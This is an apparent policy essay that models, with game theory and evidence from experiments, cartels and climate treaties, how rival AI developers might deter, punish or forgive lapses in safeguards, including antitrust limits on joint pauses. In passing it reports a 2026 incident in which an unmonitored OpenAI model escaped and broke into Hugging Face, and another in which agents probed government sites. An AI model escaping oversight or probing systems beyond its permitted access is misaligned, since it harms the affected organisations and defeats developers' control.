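At 10%, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the rival does. From 51.5% to 92.1%, a player does best by matching the rival, so mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing alone. Above 92.1%, only mutual safety is an equilibrium. The 60% group therefore faced the situation the self-protection argument describes. Relaxing against a reckless rival raised a player's expected payoff from 5.4 to 27.2, while relaxing against a safe one lowered it from 59 to 48.6.

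The results change if players can also respond to each other. The paper adds two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Being safe unconditionally is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once and safe from then on, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, that single unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players are unsafe in every round of every equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other. This favours conditional safeguards over unconditional ones, although few real races are decided by a lead of half a step.

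At 90%, a player facing a reckless rival does best by staying behind. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never risks a setback, and earns 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for one who is unsafe from the start and ties with the rival. If most of the danger falls on the leader, a developer can protect itself by letting a rival lead.

The participants were much less sensitive to the danger than these calculations suggest they should have been. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time at 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. (They added the 10% group later, and it was significantly less safe than the other two.)

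They then explored the data for other patterns, so these findings need confirmation. The clearest is that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival had made one, with odds about 2.4 times as high. But another regression allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that regression, the estimated effect on a player who had just been safe is much smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

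The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had developed safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were more likely to make another.

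The experiment gives the self-protection view some support. Many people seem to respond to a lapse by relaxing, even though nobody has published a threat to do so. Their choices don't show whether they wanted to protect themselves or to get even, and at 90% they often took risks that didn't protect them at all. A larger problem is that one player's unsafe choices never endangered the other. AI developers share some of the danger, which is why a wronged developer might want to call off its own response, and the experiment doesn't test this.

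### What safeguards cost in 2026

Evidence from the industry is less clear-cut, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. The most specific figure is the overhead of roughly 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this figure applies only to the inference compute (the computing capacity used to run models) that the company monitors. If that is only a small part of all OpenAI's computing, the overhead is much less than a fifth of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the share it monitors and won't pass the cost on to customers.

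Delay may matter more. OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 18 August 2026 it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra that needed more secure environments.

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed government sites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This is the pause that OpenAI said put it at a competitive disadvantage. It may have been fairly short, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

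Safeguards also cost OpenAI some sales. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would get Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities, although OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A rival with a similar model and looser limits could sell to the organisations OpenAI turns away.

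OpenAI's rivals did not slow down with it in August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, citing a 186-page risk report. The news site PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. This supports the claim that one developer's restraint doesn't make the others stop. It is much weaker evidence that careless developers overtake careful ones, because Anthropic's stated reason for continuing was that it had already been careful enough.

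Anthropic's own record suggests that some safeguards are affordable. Besides the protections it introduced at reasonable cost, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June. One of its product executives called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Investors don't appear to have minded, since Anthropic has announced a funding round that values it at $965 billion. A valuation reflects many things besides safeguards, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that a careful developer soon becomes irrelevant.

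### What weak safeguards cost OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an AI developer being harmed by its own weak safeguards, though OpenAI had not deliberately relaxed them to gain an advantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Axios reports that OpenAI later tested the safeguards its released products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to this test.

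The direct costs were modest. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, while The Next Web puts the company's commitments to AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also had to bring in the security company CrowdStrike to help review the incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved.

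The lost time did OpenAI more harm. OpenAI links the two-week pause in some of its frontier training directly to the incident, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. It went through much of what penance would have imposed, a period of strict safeguards while its competitors carried on, without any rival having to relax its own safeguards. A developer that expects such consequences has a reason not to lapse even if it thinks every relaxation clause is a bluff.

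This settles little, as a rough comparison shows. A 20% monitoring overhead for a year uses as much computing capacity as about ten weeks of the monitored work. The August pause lasted two weeks and the September pause perhaps another month, so by this measure a year of monitoring is a bigger loss than both pauses together. The comparison is too favourable to relaxing monitoring, though, because OpenAI can buy more capacity but not more time, and a pause stops the work, while monitoring only makes it more expensive. Monitoring might also have prevented further incidents, including worse ones.

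The evidence is also biased in the other direction. A developer that skips a safeguard without incident has no reason to announce it, so the known cases are mostly those that went wrong. The average lapse therefore probably harms the developer less than the Hugging Face incident harmed OpenAI.

In the model, a developer that relaxes alone gains 4r in competition and suffers harm of 5r², so it benefits overall if r is below 0.8, and benefits most at 0.4. If the harm it suffers doubles because its models have become more dangerous, it benefits only below 0.4, and most at 0.2. Small savings on monitoring or testing are therefore likely to remain tempting, while a large relaxation becomes less worthwhile with each generation of models.

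OpenAI's behaviour in August suggests that its leaders saw it this way. They accepted the overhead and delays even though Anthropic had just said it saw no need to slow down. Altman said that getting AI safety right is "more important than any company's momentum", though he still expected to release new models soon. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but told Axios that its duration and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

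If OpenAI's leaders believe that a large relaxation would hurt their own company, a rival has little reason to expect them to make one in self-protection. A threat of a small relaxation may still be credible, but a threat of a larger one would again need penance or a norm to support it.

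## Whether rival developers can forgive a lapse, and whether forgiveness weakens deterrence

To forgive a lapse, two developers must be able to talk, and each must believe that the other will then restore its safeguards. Renegotiation theory mostly assumes both. In practice, American antitrust law makes some of these talks risky, and outsiders can't easily check a company's safeguards. These obstacles may strengthen deterrence, because a developer that can't count on forgiveness has more to lose from a lapse.

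### What antitrust law lets developers agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

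The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once defined safety thresholds are met. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a formal pausing agreement, a court might hold it illegal per se. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

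Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for leaving would help make a pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous because they help to prove that an agreement exists. The developers also couldn't be sure that a court would accept safety as a justification. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient about AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

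Pauses are the hardest form of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) also discusses joint safety testing, incident warnings, shared computing capacity and common technical standards. Much of this might survive a legal challenge, though uncertainty alone can deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they mainly tested models they had already released, possibly because they feared how regulators would view cooperation on unreleased ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can share safety information.

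The law therefore probably makes some amnesties riskier than others. An agreement to resume monitoring or tighten security hardly limits anyone's output, while an agreement to resume delaying releases and restricting access might. Penance could be even harder to defend, because the two developers would be agreeing that one holds back while the other takes its customers. That looks a lot like the division of markets that courts also condemn per se. A relaxation clause that one company publishes on its own avoids the problem because it isn't an agreement.

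The law changed little in the first half of 2026. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By late June 2026 they had opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents had asked them to protect safety work. Felstead would also like Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shields qualifying joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages but excludes agreements that restrict output. A statute requiring developers to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be complying with the law rather than conspiring, but Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent.

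### How a cost of talking can protect a threat

McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that banning firms from discussing prices may make collusion easier. If meetings are costly, firms can't easily meet again after one of them cheats and call off the punishment, so the threat of punishment is more credible. Firms may therefore benefit from a law that makes meetings costly, but not so costly that they can't meet to reach an agreement in the first place.

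Both limits appear in the developers' game. Suppose the punishment for a lapse is for both developers to relax their safeguards by 0.4 for one period, which lowers each one's payoff by 1.6. To agree on an amnesty they must talk, and the legal risk of talking lowers each one's payoff by c. They will talk if c is below 1.6 and carry out the punishment if c is above 1.6. In the second case, the threat deters lapses if δ is at least 0.5, as before.

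A smaller cost can be enough, because the lapsed developer has to pay it too. With δ = 0.9, the lapse is worth the following:

| Cost of talking to each developer | What happens after the lapse | Lapsed developer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They agree on an amnesty | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | They agree on an amnesty | +0.35 |
| 1.2 | They agree on an amnesty | −0.28 |
| 2 | Both relax for one period | −0.64 |

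Once the loss c from an amnesty reaches about 0.89, a developer no longer gains from a lapse, even though the developers still forgive each other for any c up to 1.6. Between these values, that loss deters lapses in place of the punishment, and nobody has to relax safeguards a second time.

The cost of talking can also be too high. If the developers start in a race that gives each of them −1.6 per period, an agreement on mutual restraint is worth 16 to each at δ = 0.9, so they won't hold the first conversation if it costs more than that. Ending a permanent race is worth the same 16 when the race is a punishment, so any cost high enough to stop the developers from calling off permanent relaxation would also have prevented the original agreement.

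Some experimental evidence supports McCutcheon. In *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?*, Andersson and Wengström had pairs of players compete repeatedly on price and send each other non-binding messages. Messages were free for one group, cheap for another and expensive for a third. Players who had to pay for messages sent fewer of them, charged significantly higher prices and kept to their agreements better. We would expect this if expensive messages made forgiveness harder, but paying to send a message may also have convinced the other player that the sender was serious.

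Antitrust law probably protects AI developers' threats much less than this suggests. The legal risk comes from agreements, and developers may be able to forgive a lapse without one. Each can announce publicly that it has decided to restore its full safeguards and hopes others will do the same. If they do nothing more, an amnesty carries almost no legal risk.

Legal reform could make forgiveness even easier. A general exemption for safety agreements would help developers agree on restraint, but it would also help them overlook a lapse. Narrower protection might avoid the second effect. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies can ask for the department's view of a specific proposal in advance. If developers had obtained a favourable opinion on a plan for mutual restraint that included punishments, the opinion would not cover an amnesty they improvised after a lapse,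 so the amnesty would still be legally risky.

### How much trust an amnesty needs

Public announcements are cheap, but each developer has to decide whether to believe the other's. Suppose that after a lapse both announce that they will skip the period of mutual relaxation, and that neither can verify what the other does until the period is over. If one of them breaks the amnesty, this counts as a new lapse, and both relax for the following period. At δ = 0.9, a developer faces these totals:

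| | Other developer restores | Other developer stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restores** | 0 | −3.84 |
| **Developer stays relaxed** | −0.64 | −1.6 |

A developer should restore its safeguards only if it is at least 78% confident that the other will too. That confidence is hard to reach when one of the two has just broken an agreement.

The calculation also assumes that the developers would punish a broken amnesty. If they expected to forgive a broken amnesty too, no amount of trust would make restoring safeguards worthwhile. So the developers can forgive one lapse only if they expect not to forgive the next, and it isn't obvious why they should expect that.

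Verification would make an amnesty much easier to trust. As Felstead notes, it would also help a plaintiff show that the companies had an agreement.

### Experiments in which players can talk after cheating

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory directly with 346 students. Each student played a two-period game up to 20 times, each time with a new partner chosen at random. In each period, both players chose a low, medium or high price, presented under neutral labels. If both chose the high price in the first period, each earned 60. If one chose the medium price and the other the high price, the first earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low. In each of these three cases, neither player could gain by changing price alone.

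Two players who kept to the high price throughout earned 180 each. What a cheat earned depended on the second period:

| Second period after one player has cheated | Cheat's total |
|---|---|
| Both choose low | 144 |
| Both choose medium | 204 |
| Both choose high, as if nothing had happened | 234 |

Only the harshest punishment deters cheating, and under it the victim loses three-quarters of what forgiveness would bring. Players who can talk before the second period should therefore forgive any cheating, as in Ray's two-round game. In theory, nobody then chooses the high price in the first period, because cheating would go unpunished.

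The students played the first ten games without any communication, and by the tenth 86% of them chose the low price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave different groups different ways to communicate:

| Communication from the 11th game on | Choice of the high price in the first period |
|---|---|
| None | Dies out |
| Fixed messages about the first period | Rises at first, then almost disappears |
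| Fixed messages that can also name a punishment | Rises at first, then falls to 12% |
| Free chat before the game | Falls, then recovers to 72% in the last game |
| Free chat before the game and between the periods | Highest of all, with no decline |

As the theory predicted, players often forgave cheating. When one player had cheated and the two could chat afterwards, at least one of them proposed the high price in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs then chose it. Of the honest players who were cheated, 65% went back to the high price, compared with 45% where no second chat was possible. In the 15th and 16th games, a player in the group with two chats gained 35 on average by breaking an agreement to charge the high price. Cheating still stayed rare, and this group colluded more than any other.

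Cooper and Kühn think this happened because victims could tell the cheats off. About 73% of victims did so, often in language the instructions had asked them to avoid. As with penance, the victim loses nothing by a telling-off and may well enjoy it, so victim and cheat have no shared interest in skipping it. In a follow-up experiment, players could send only fixed messages between periods, which left no room for insults, and this second round of communication made no difference to collusion.

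However, the evidence that reproach deterred anyone is indirect. Cooper and Kühn divide the 76 students in this group into 56 who were never told off and 20 who were. The first group broke 2% of their agreements and the second 49%. After a telling-off, the second group's rate of cheating rose slightly, to 52%. Part of the difference between the groups comes from how they were divided, because students who cheated were usually told off and so ended up among the 20. Perhaps most of the students disliked breaking their word, though that would not explain why students broke it more often when they could chat only once.

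Another experiment came out as the theory predicts. In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2011) compared a two-stage game in which players could talk only at the start with one in which they could also talk between the stages. Messages at the start increased cooperation significantly only if the players could not talk again later. In the published version (2012), they make the slightly weaker claim that later talk significantly reduced the effect of the early messages. Cooper and Kühn, whose own result was different, attribute the difference to this experiment's limited set of messages, which ruled out verbal punishment.

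AI developers can talk freely to each other, so Cooper and Kühn's free chat is the closer match. But Cooper and Kühn doubt their result carries over to companies. Managers may feel responsible to their colleagues rather than to people at a rival firm, and may see cheating a competitor as part of the game, as poker players see bluffing. Companies may also select for people who don't mind being told off. Even if developers behaved like the students, about 45% of randomly chosen pairs would include one of the 20 who kept cheating.

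Forgiveness was also easier for the students than it would be for developers. In the second period, a student who expected the other to choose the high price did best to choose it too. In the developers' game, a developer always gains in the current period by relaxing its safeguards, so each has to worry that the other will exploit an amnesty. A third of the cheated students refused to forgive even though the other student had nothing to gain by exploiting them, so developers might refuse more often.

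Cooper and Kühn also compared explicit and vague threats. When players could chat only before the game, an explicit threat to choose the low price after cheating made its recipient about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, while a vague threat of punishment had no significant effect. When players could also chat between periods, vague threats reduced cheating by about 25 points and explicit ones had no significant effect. The second result is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's clause, which is vague: under it, the company "could" adjust its safeguards. But threats of either kind were uncommon in that group, and Cooper and Kühn suspect that vague threats worked there because recipients feared being scolded. If so, OpenAI's clause might deter rivals because they fear public blame, largely regardless of whether OpenAI ever relaxed its safeguards.

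The players with fixed messages made many explicit threats, but in 90% of them the punishment was the medium price, which still left cheating profitable. Players who received such threats cheated no less than other players.

### How a sugar cartel punished its members

In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all the cane-sugar refining capacity in the United States formed the Sugar Institute. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal. Louis Placé, vice president of the refiner McCahan, attended its meetings and wrote more than 500 pages of notes between January 1929 and mid-1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues and was very candid about how the refiners treated each other's violations.

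The Institute banned secret discounts and anything that might conceal one, such as quantity discounts, generous credit or late delivery, but it did not fix prices. The refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar when the Institute began, which more than doubled their markup as a share of the price.

The refiners met every week, so they could renegotiate often. Nobody suggested meeting less often to make punishments more credible. Placé's notes also don't record any refiner bargaining its way out of a punishment, or anyone withdrawing a threat.

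The punishments were mild to begin with, though. The refiners generally let occasional violations pass, after trying to establish whether they were deliberate. They answered open or persistent violations by breaking the same rule to about the same extent. When Arbuckle Brothers temporarily stopped following the Institute's sugar standards, two competitors stopped too. The only harsher response was to widespread cheating in the South, when the Californian refiner C&H threatened to ask for the suspension of the Institute's entire code in Texas.

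Some of the Institute's arrangements resembled relaxation clauses. Customers were supposed to take delivery within 30 days, but for a short time the refiners had an unannounced understanding that each could take as long as the slowest. When the refiner Savannah wanted to resign because of competition from the Cuban refiner Hershey, the Institute allowed its members to meet that competition if they first named the competitor and the territory. When the refiner Godchaux secretly retaliated against another, the refiners objected that it should have done so openly. OpenAI has similarly promised to announce any relaxation.

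These punishments were not price wars, and Placé's notes contain no case of penance, in which a violator holds back while its victim catches up. The closest is a discussion of Colonial, a refiner that had lost so much business that others thought it should have some way to recover. It is unclear whether anything came of this. American, the largest refiner, twice proposed fixed shares of production, which would have given the members a basis for compensating each other, but they never agreed on any. The Institute's lawyer would not let them discuss control of production in a way that could have produced results. AI developers' lawyers would probably set similar limits on any attempt to arrange penance.

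The refiners' actions look most like self-protection, which requires no norm and leaves no punishment to call off once the violation has stopped. As one would expect from the model, the refiners stopped violations from spreading but tolerated many small ones.

The Institute's members could forgive a brief violation because it cost them only some sales, whereas a brief lapse by an AI developer might cause the severe harm that safeguards exist to prevent. The Institute also made violations easier to detect by auditing members, paying for investigations, and circulating weekly figures that showed who was likely to deliver late. AI developers have nothing comparable, so they would notice lapses later and match them more slowly.

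A threat from another cartel comes closer to penance. Cooper and Kühn quote a 1985 European Commission decision on wood pulp producers. Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, would respect the leading Spanish producer's position in Spain as long as that producer raised its prices elsewhere. If Finncell heard again of prices below $360, it would reconsider its sales in Spain. Selling more there might well have been profitable for Finncell, which would then have had no reason to forgive.

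### What the developers offered each other in 2026

AI developers' public proposals focus on starting joint restraint and include little about punishment. In an essay that Felstead discusses in June 2026, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its leading competitors did too and could prove it. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

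This offer is open to any developer, whatever it has done before. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. That list doesn't include what a developer would owe the others if it broke the pause. The November call for common safety standards by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also concerns future conduct.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme goes further in this direction because, unlike penance, it makes rivals hold back too when one developer's model fails a test. The scheme may well be the best response to a failed test, which is not itself a lapse. But a developer that rushed to a dangerous capability first would lose little ground to its competitors.

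The developers seem ready in principle to agree on restraint without a penalty, but it is unclear whether they would trust each other enough to act on it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, but it acted alone and because of its own security failure. Anthropic's offer depends on a verification system that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic has given up nothing for it so far.

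The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the closest thing to a test of forgiveness, but it was a poor test because OpenAI's safeguards had failed by accident and Anthropic had given up its own relaxation clause five months earlier. No rival appears to have announced that it was relaxing its safeguards in response. The rivals may have seen nothing to punish, so this isn't clear evidence of forgiveness.

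Anthropic said it would organise conversations with other AI companies, policymakers and researchers about better options for coordination in the months after its essay. If the developers want a penalty for breaking a pause, they will have to agree on it in conversations like these, before anyone lapses. An agreement that sets only the start and end of a pause would leave the first developer to break it 0.8 better off, with a strong incentive to propose starting again.

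## What changes with more than two developers

With two developers, penance works because the wronged developer gains from punishing the other. When one of four developers lapses, it wrongs the other three. If all three then relax their safeguards, each wins customers from the lapsed developer but not from the other two punishers, and each suffers the harm from all three relaxations. Each additional punisher reduces what the others gain and increases the harm they suffer, until the punishers would rather forgive the lapse.

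Most of the work on this problem concerns environmental treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, and no court can make it keep its word.

### How many can cooperate if everyone punishes

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, assumes N identical and very patient countries that each either cooperate or defect. When z countries cooperate, a country that defects gets bz and one that cooperates gets dz − c. Cooperating costs a country c, and each country that cooperates adds b to the payoff of every defector and d to the payoff of every cooperator, including itself. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b > 0, that defecting is always best in a single round, and that the countries do best as a group if all cooperate.

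His punishment is one period of penance in which all the other countries defect. Each punisher gets b in that period, because only the offender is cooperating. If the punishers forgave the offender, each would get dN − c. They therefore prefer to punish only if b is at least dN − c, which means that

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Each additional country raises the value of forgiving but doesn't change the value of punishing. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. The limit is four with b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, and 150 with b = d = 1 and c = 149.

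In the last example, all 150 countries can sustain cooperation, but each gains only 1 from it. In the first example, each would gain 446 if all 150 cooperated, but no more than two can hold each other to an agreement. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among all the world's countries only when they gain little from it. He thinks this was true of the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had adopted one. By the same logic, a large group of AI developers could most easily agree on safeguards that nearly all of them would keep anyway.

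Countries that keep every treaty they sign may still fail to cooperate, because they can decline to sign. Barrett gives an example with five countries, b = d = 3 and c = 4. Two sign and cooperate, and get 2 each. The other three do nothing and get 6 each, and if one of them joined, it would get only 5. AI developers can likewise decline to join a common standard.

Barrett warns against applying his theory to firms without care, because firms whose cooperation is illegal may be unable to negotiate openly.

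### Promising less, or punishing with fewer

There are two ways around Barrett's limit. We can compare them using an example of ten countries with b = d = 1 and c = 3. Full cooperation would give each country a payoff of 7, but by Barrett's formula only four countries can sustain cooperation.

One way is to ask less of everybody. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett shows that, under a somewhat weaker standard of rationality than usual, countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". Each country can now choose any level of effort between 0 and 1. After a lapse, the offender makes a full effort for a while and the others reduce theirs. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) gives the highest payoff per country that survives renegotiation as b²(n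 − 1)/c, where n is the number of countries. In the example this payoff is 3, which the ten countries reach if each makes 43% of the full effort. The punishment is mild, since the other nine only cut their effort to 33%.

The conflict between breadth and depth may come partly from requiring all members to adopt the same level of policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the conflict follows from assuming this requirement, and that for many problems it disappears if members can adopt different levels.

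The other way is to keep the full effort and limit who punishes. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) divides the world into two regions, each with its own agreement. Only members from the offender's own region punish a lapse. When b = d, each agreement needs more than c/b members to deter lapses and can have at most 1 + c/b. The other region's members cooperate whether or not the offender's neighbours punish it, so they don't affect the neighbours' choice. Each region can therefore have as many members as a single treaty could, which doubles total membership. When d is larger than b, a bigger agreement in one region means the other region's agreement can have fewer members.

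Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, go further and let only m countries punish, however many have signed. Again for very patient countries, everyone can cooperate fully if

(c − b − (d − b)n)/b < m ≤ (c − (d − b)n)/b

When b = d, this reduces to c/b − 1 < m ≤ c/b. A punisher saves the cost c but loses b for each of the m countries that stop cooperating, itself included, so it is willing to punish only if bm ≤ c. A country that lapses gains c − b and then loses bm during its penance, so deterring it requires bm > c − b. In the example, m must be exactly 3.

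| Scheme | Countries that cooperate | Effort | Countries that punish a lapse | Payoff to each cooperating country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty in which all other members punish | 4 | full | 3 | 1 |
| Consensus treaty | 10 | 43% | 9, mildly | 3 |
| Two regional agreements | 8 | full | 3 | 5 |
| Three chosen punishers | 10 | full | 3 | 7 |

All the schemes that require full effort use three punishers. They differ only in how many other countries may belong to the agreement without punishing.

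Barrett had considered using fewer punishers but rejected the idea because he requires every country except the offender to prefer the punishment to forgiveness. A bystander, meaning a country that neither lapsed nor punishes, never prefers the punishment, because it keeps cooperating in full while fewer countries cooperate with it. Froyn and Hovi require only that the punishers not prefer forgiveness. Farrell and Maskin's weak test supports them, since under it one punisher who does not prefer forgiveness is enough to block it.

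*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) has the climate model closest to the developers' game. Countries can choose any level of emissions, and the cost of cutting them rises with the square of the cut. If only a limited number of countries punish a violation, an efficient agreement among all countries survives renegotiation when the discount factor is high enough, which requires violations to be detected quickly. Fujita and Takashima point out that the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and that its reporting rules would have revealed a violation two or three years after that at the earliest. With such delays, an agreement among all countries may have to require smaller cuts.

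### Four developers

The model of the AI race extends to four developers if each one competes against the average of the others. Developer i's payoff in a period is then

g(r_i − average of the others' r) − (k/2)(sum of all four r²)

With g = 4 and k = 10 as before, a developer that relaxes alone still does best at 0.4 and gains 0.8. Each of the others loses 1.33, of which 0.53 comes from competition and 0.8 from harm.

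Suppose that the lapsed developer restores its safeguards and m of the others relax by r for one period. Two conditions have to hold:

- The lapsed developer loses 4mr/3 in competition and 5mr² through harm. For very patient developers, the sum must be at least 0.8 to deter the lapse. As with two developers, the same condition makes it accept penance.
- Each punisher gains 4r − 4(m − 1)r/3 in competition and loses 5mr² through harm. The difference must not be negative, or the punishers would rather forgive.

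| Punishers | Loss to the lapsed developer | Smallest r that deters | Gain to each punisher | Largest r a punisher would keep to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4r + 15r² | 0.133 | 4r/3 − 15r² | 0.089 |
| 2 | 8r/3 + 10r² | 0.179 | 8r/3 − 10r² | 0.267 |
| 1 | 4r/3 + 5r² | 0.288 | 4r − 5r² | 0.8 |

If all three wronged developers punish, no size of relaxation works. Any relaxation large enough to deter a lapse also hurts the punishers, so all four would agree to drop it. A longer penance doesn't help, because with a relaxation of 0.089 the lapsed developer could stay relaxed and be about 0.33 per period better off than under mutual restraint, however long the others kept punishing.

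With three developers in total, both wronged developers can punish, and any relaxation between 0.146 and 0.2 works. Four developers are too many by a small margin, so the limit in this model is three, although it would change with g and k.

With four developers, the range of relaxations that work is narrow when two of them punish and wide when only one does. Both ranges are somewhat narrower when developers are less patient. At δ = 0.9, the smallest relaxation that deters a lapse is 0.193 with two punishers and 0.309 with one. A single punisher that relaxes by 0.4 deters a lapse only if δ is at least 0.6, compared with 1/3 with two developers, because the punisher now takes customers from three rivals and the lapsed developer loses fewer.

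Two punishers are safer than one because harm grows with the square of each relaxation. With the smallest relaxations that deter, two punishers cause each developer harm of 0.32, while one causes 0.42. Three would cause only 0.27, but their threat would not be credible because the reward for punishing would be split among too many developers.

With a single punisher, some size of relaxation works for any number of developers. The smallest size that works rises towards 0.4 as the number of developers grows, because each rival loses fewer customers to the punisher. With many developers, almost all of the deterrence comes from the danger that the punisher creates for everyone. Even with four, that danger accounts for slightly more than half of the lapsed developer's loss at the smallest size that works.

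Barrett's other remedy, promising less, also works here. Suppose all four developers normally relax by 0.085, which gives each of them about −0.145 per period. After a lapse, the lapsed developer restores full safeguards for one period while the other three relax by 0.151. Each punisher then gets −0.141, slightly more than usual. A lapsed developer that refused to restore its safeguards would get −0.146, slightly less than usual. All three can therefore punish if the developers are patient enough. But under this agreement every developer relaxes its safeguards somewhat, even when everyone complies.

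OpenAI's clause has no rule about how many developers may respond to the same lapse. If all the leading developers had such a clause, one lapse would entitle all the others to relax at once, and no size of relaxation works in that case. Developers might also misread each other, because one that sees two rivals relax can't easily tell which lapsed and which is responding.

### Coalitions and bystanders

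Limiting the number of punishers satisfies the weak test only because the punisher can veto any amnesty under that test. Farrell and Maskin analyzed only two players. They write that all their results extend naturally to three or more, but that they are "not convinced" their two concepts are appropriate there, because a subset of the players could also renegotiate.

For example, suppose one of the four developers has lapsed, and the plan allows a designated punisher to relax by 0.4 for a period. The punisher would gain 0.8, and the other three would lose 1.33 each. Those three can agree among themselves to forgive the lapse and to treat any relaxation by the punisher as a new lapse, with one of the two bystanders as the next punisher. The first punisher would then gain 0.8 by relaxing and lose 1.33 a period later. If δ is at least 0.6, that isn't worthwhile, so the threat of penance deters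 the punisher and the original lapse goes unpunished.

The designated punisher might ignore its three rivals and insist on the original plan. Which side gives way depends on what each expects, as with the norms discussed earlier. But a punisher that knows all three rivals have agreed on a different rule would have reason to hesitate.

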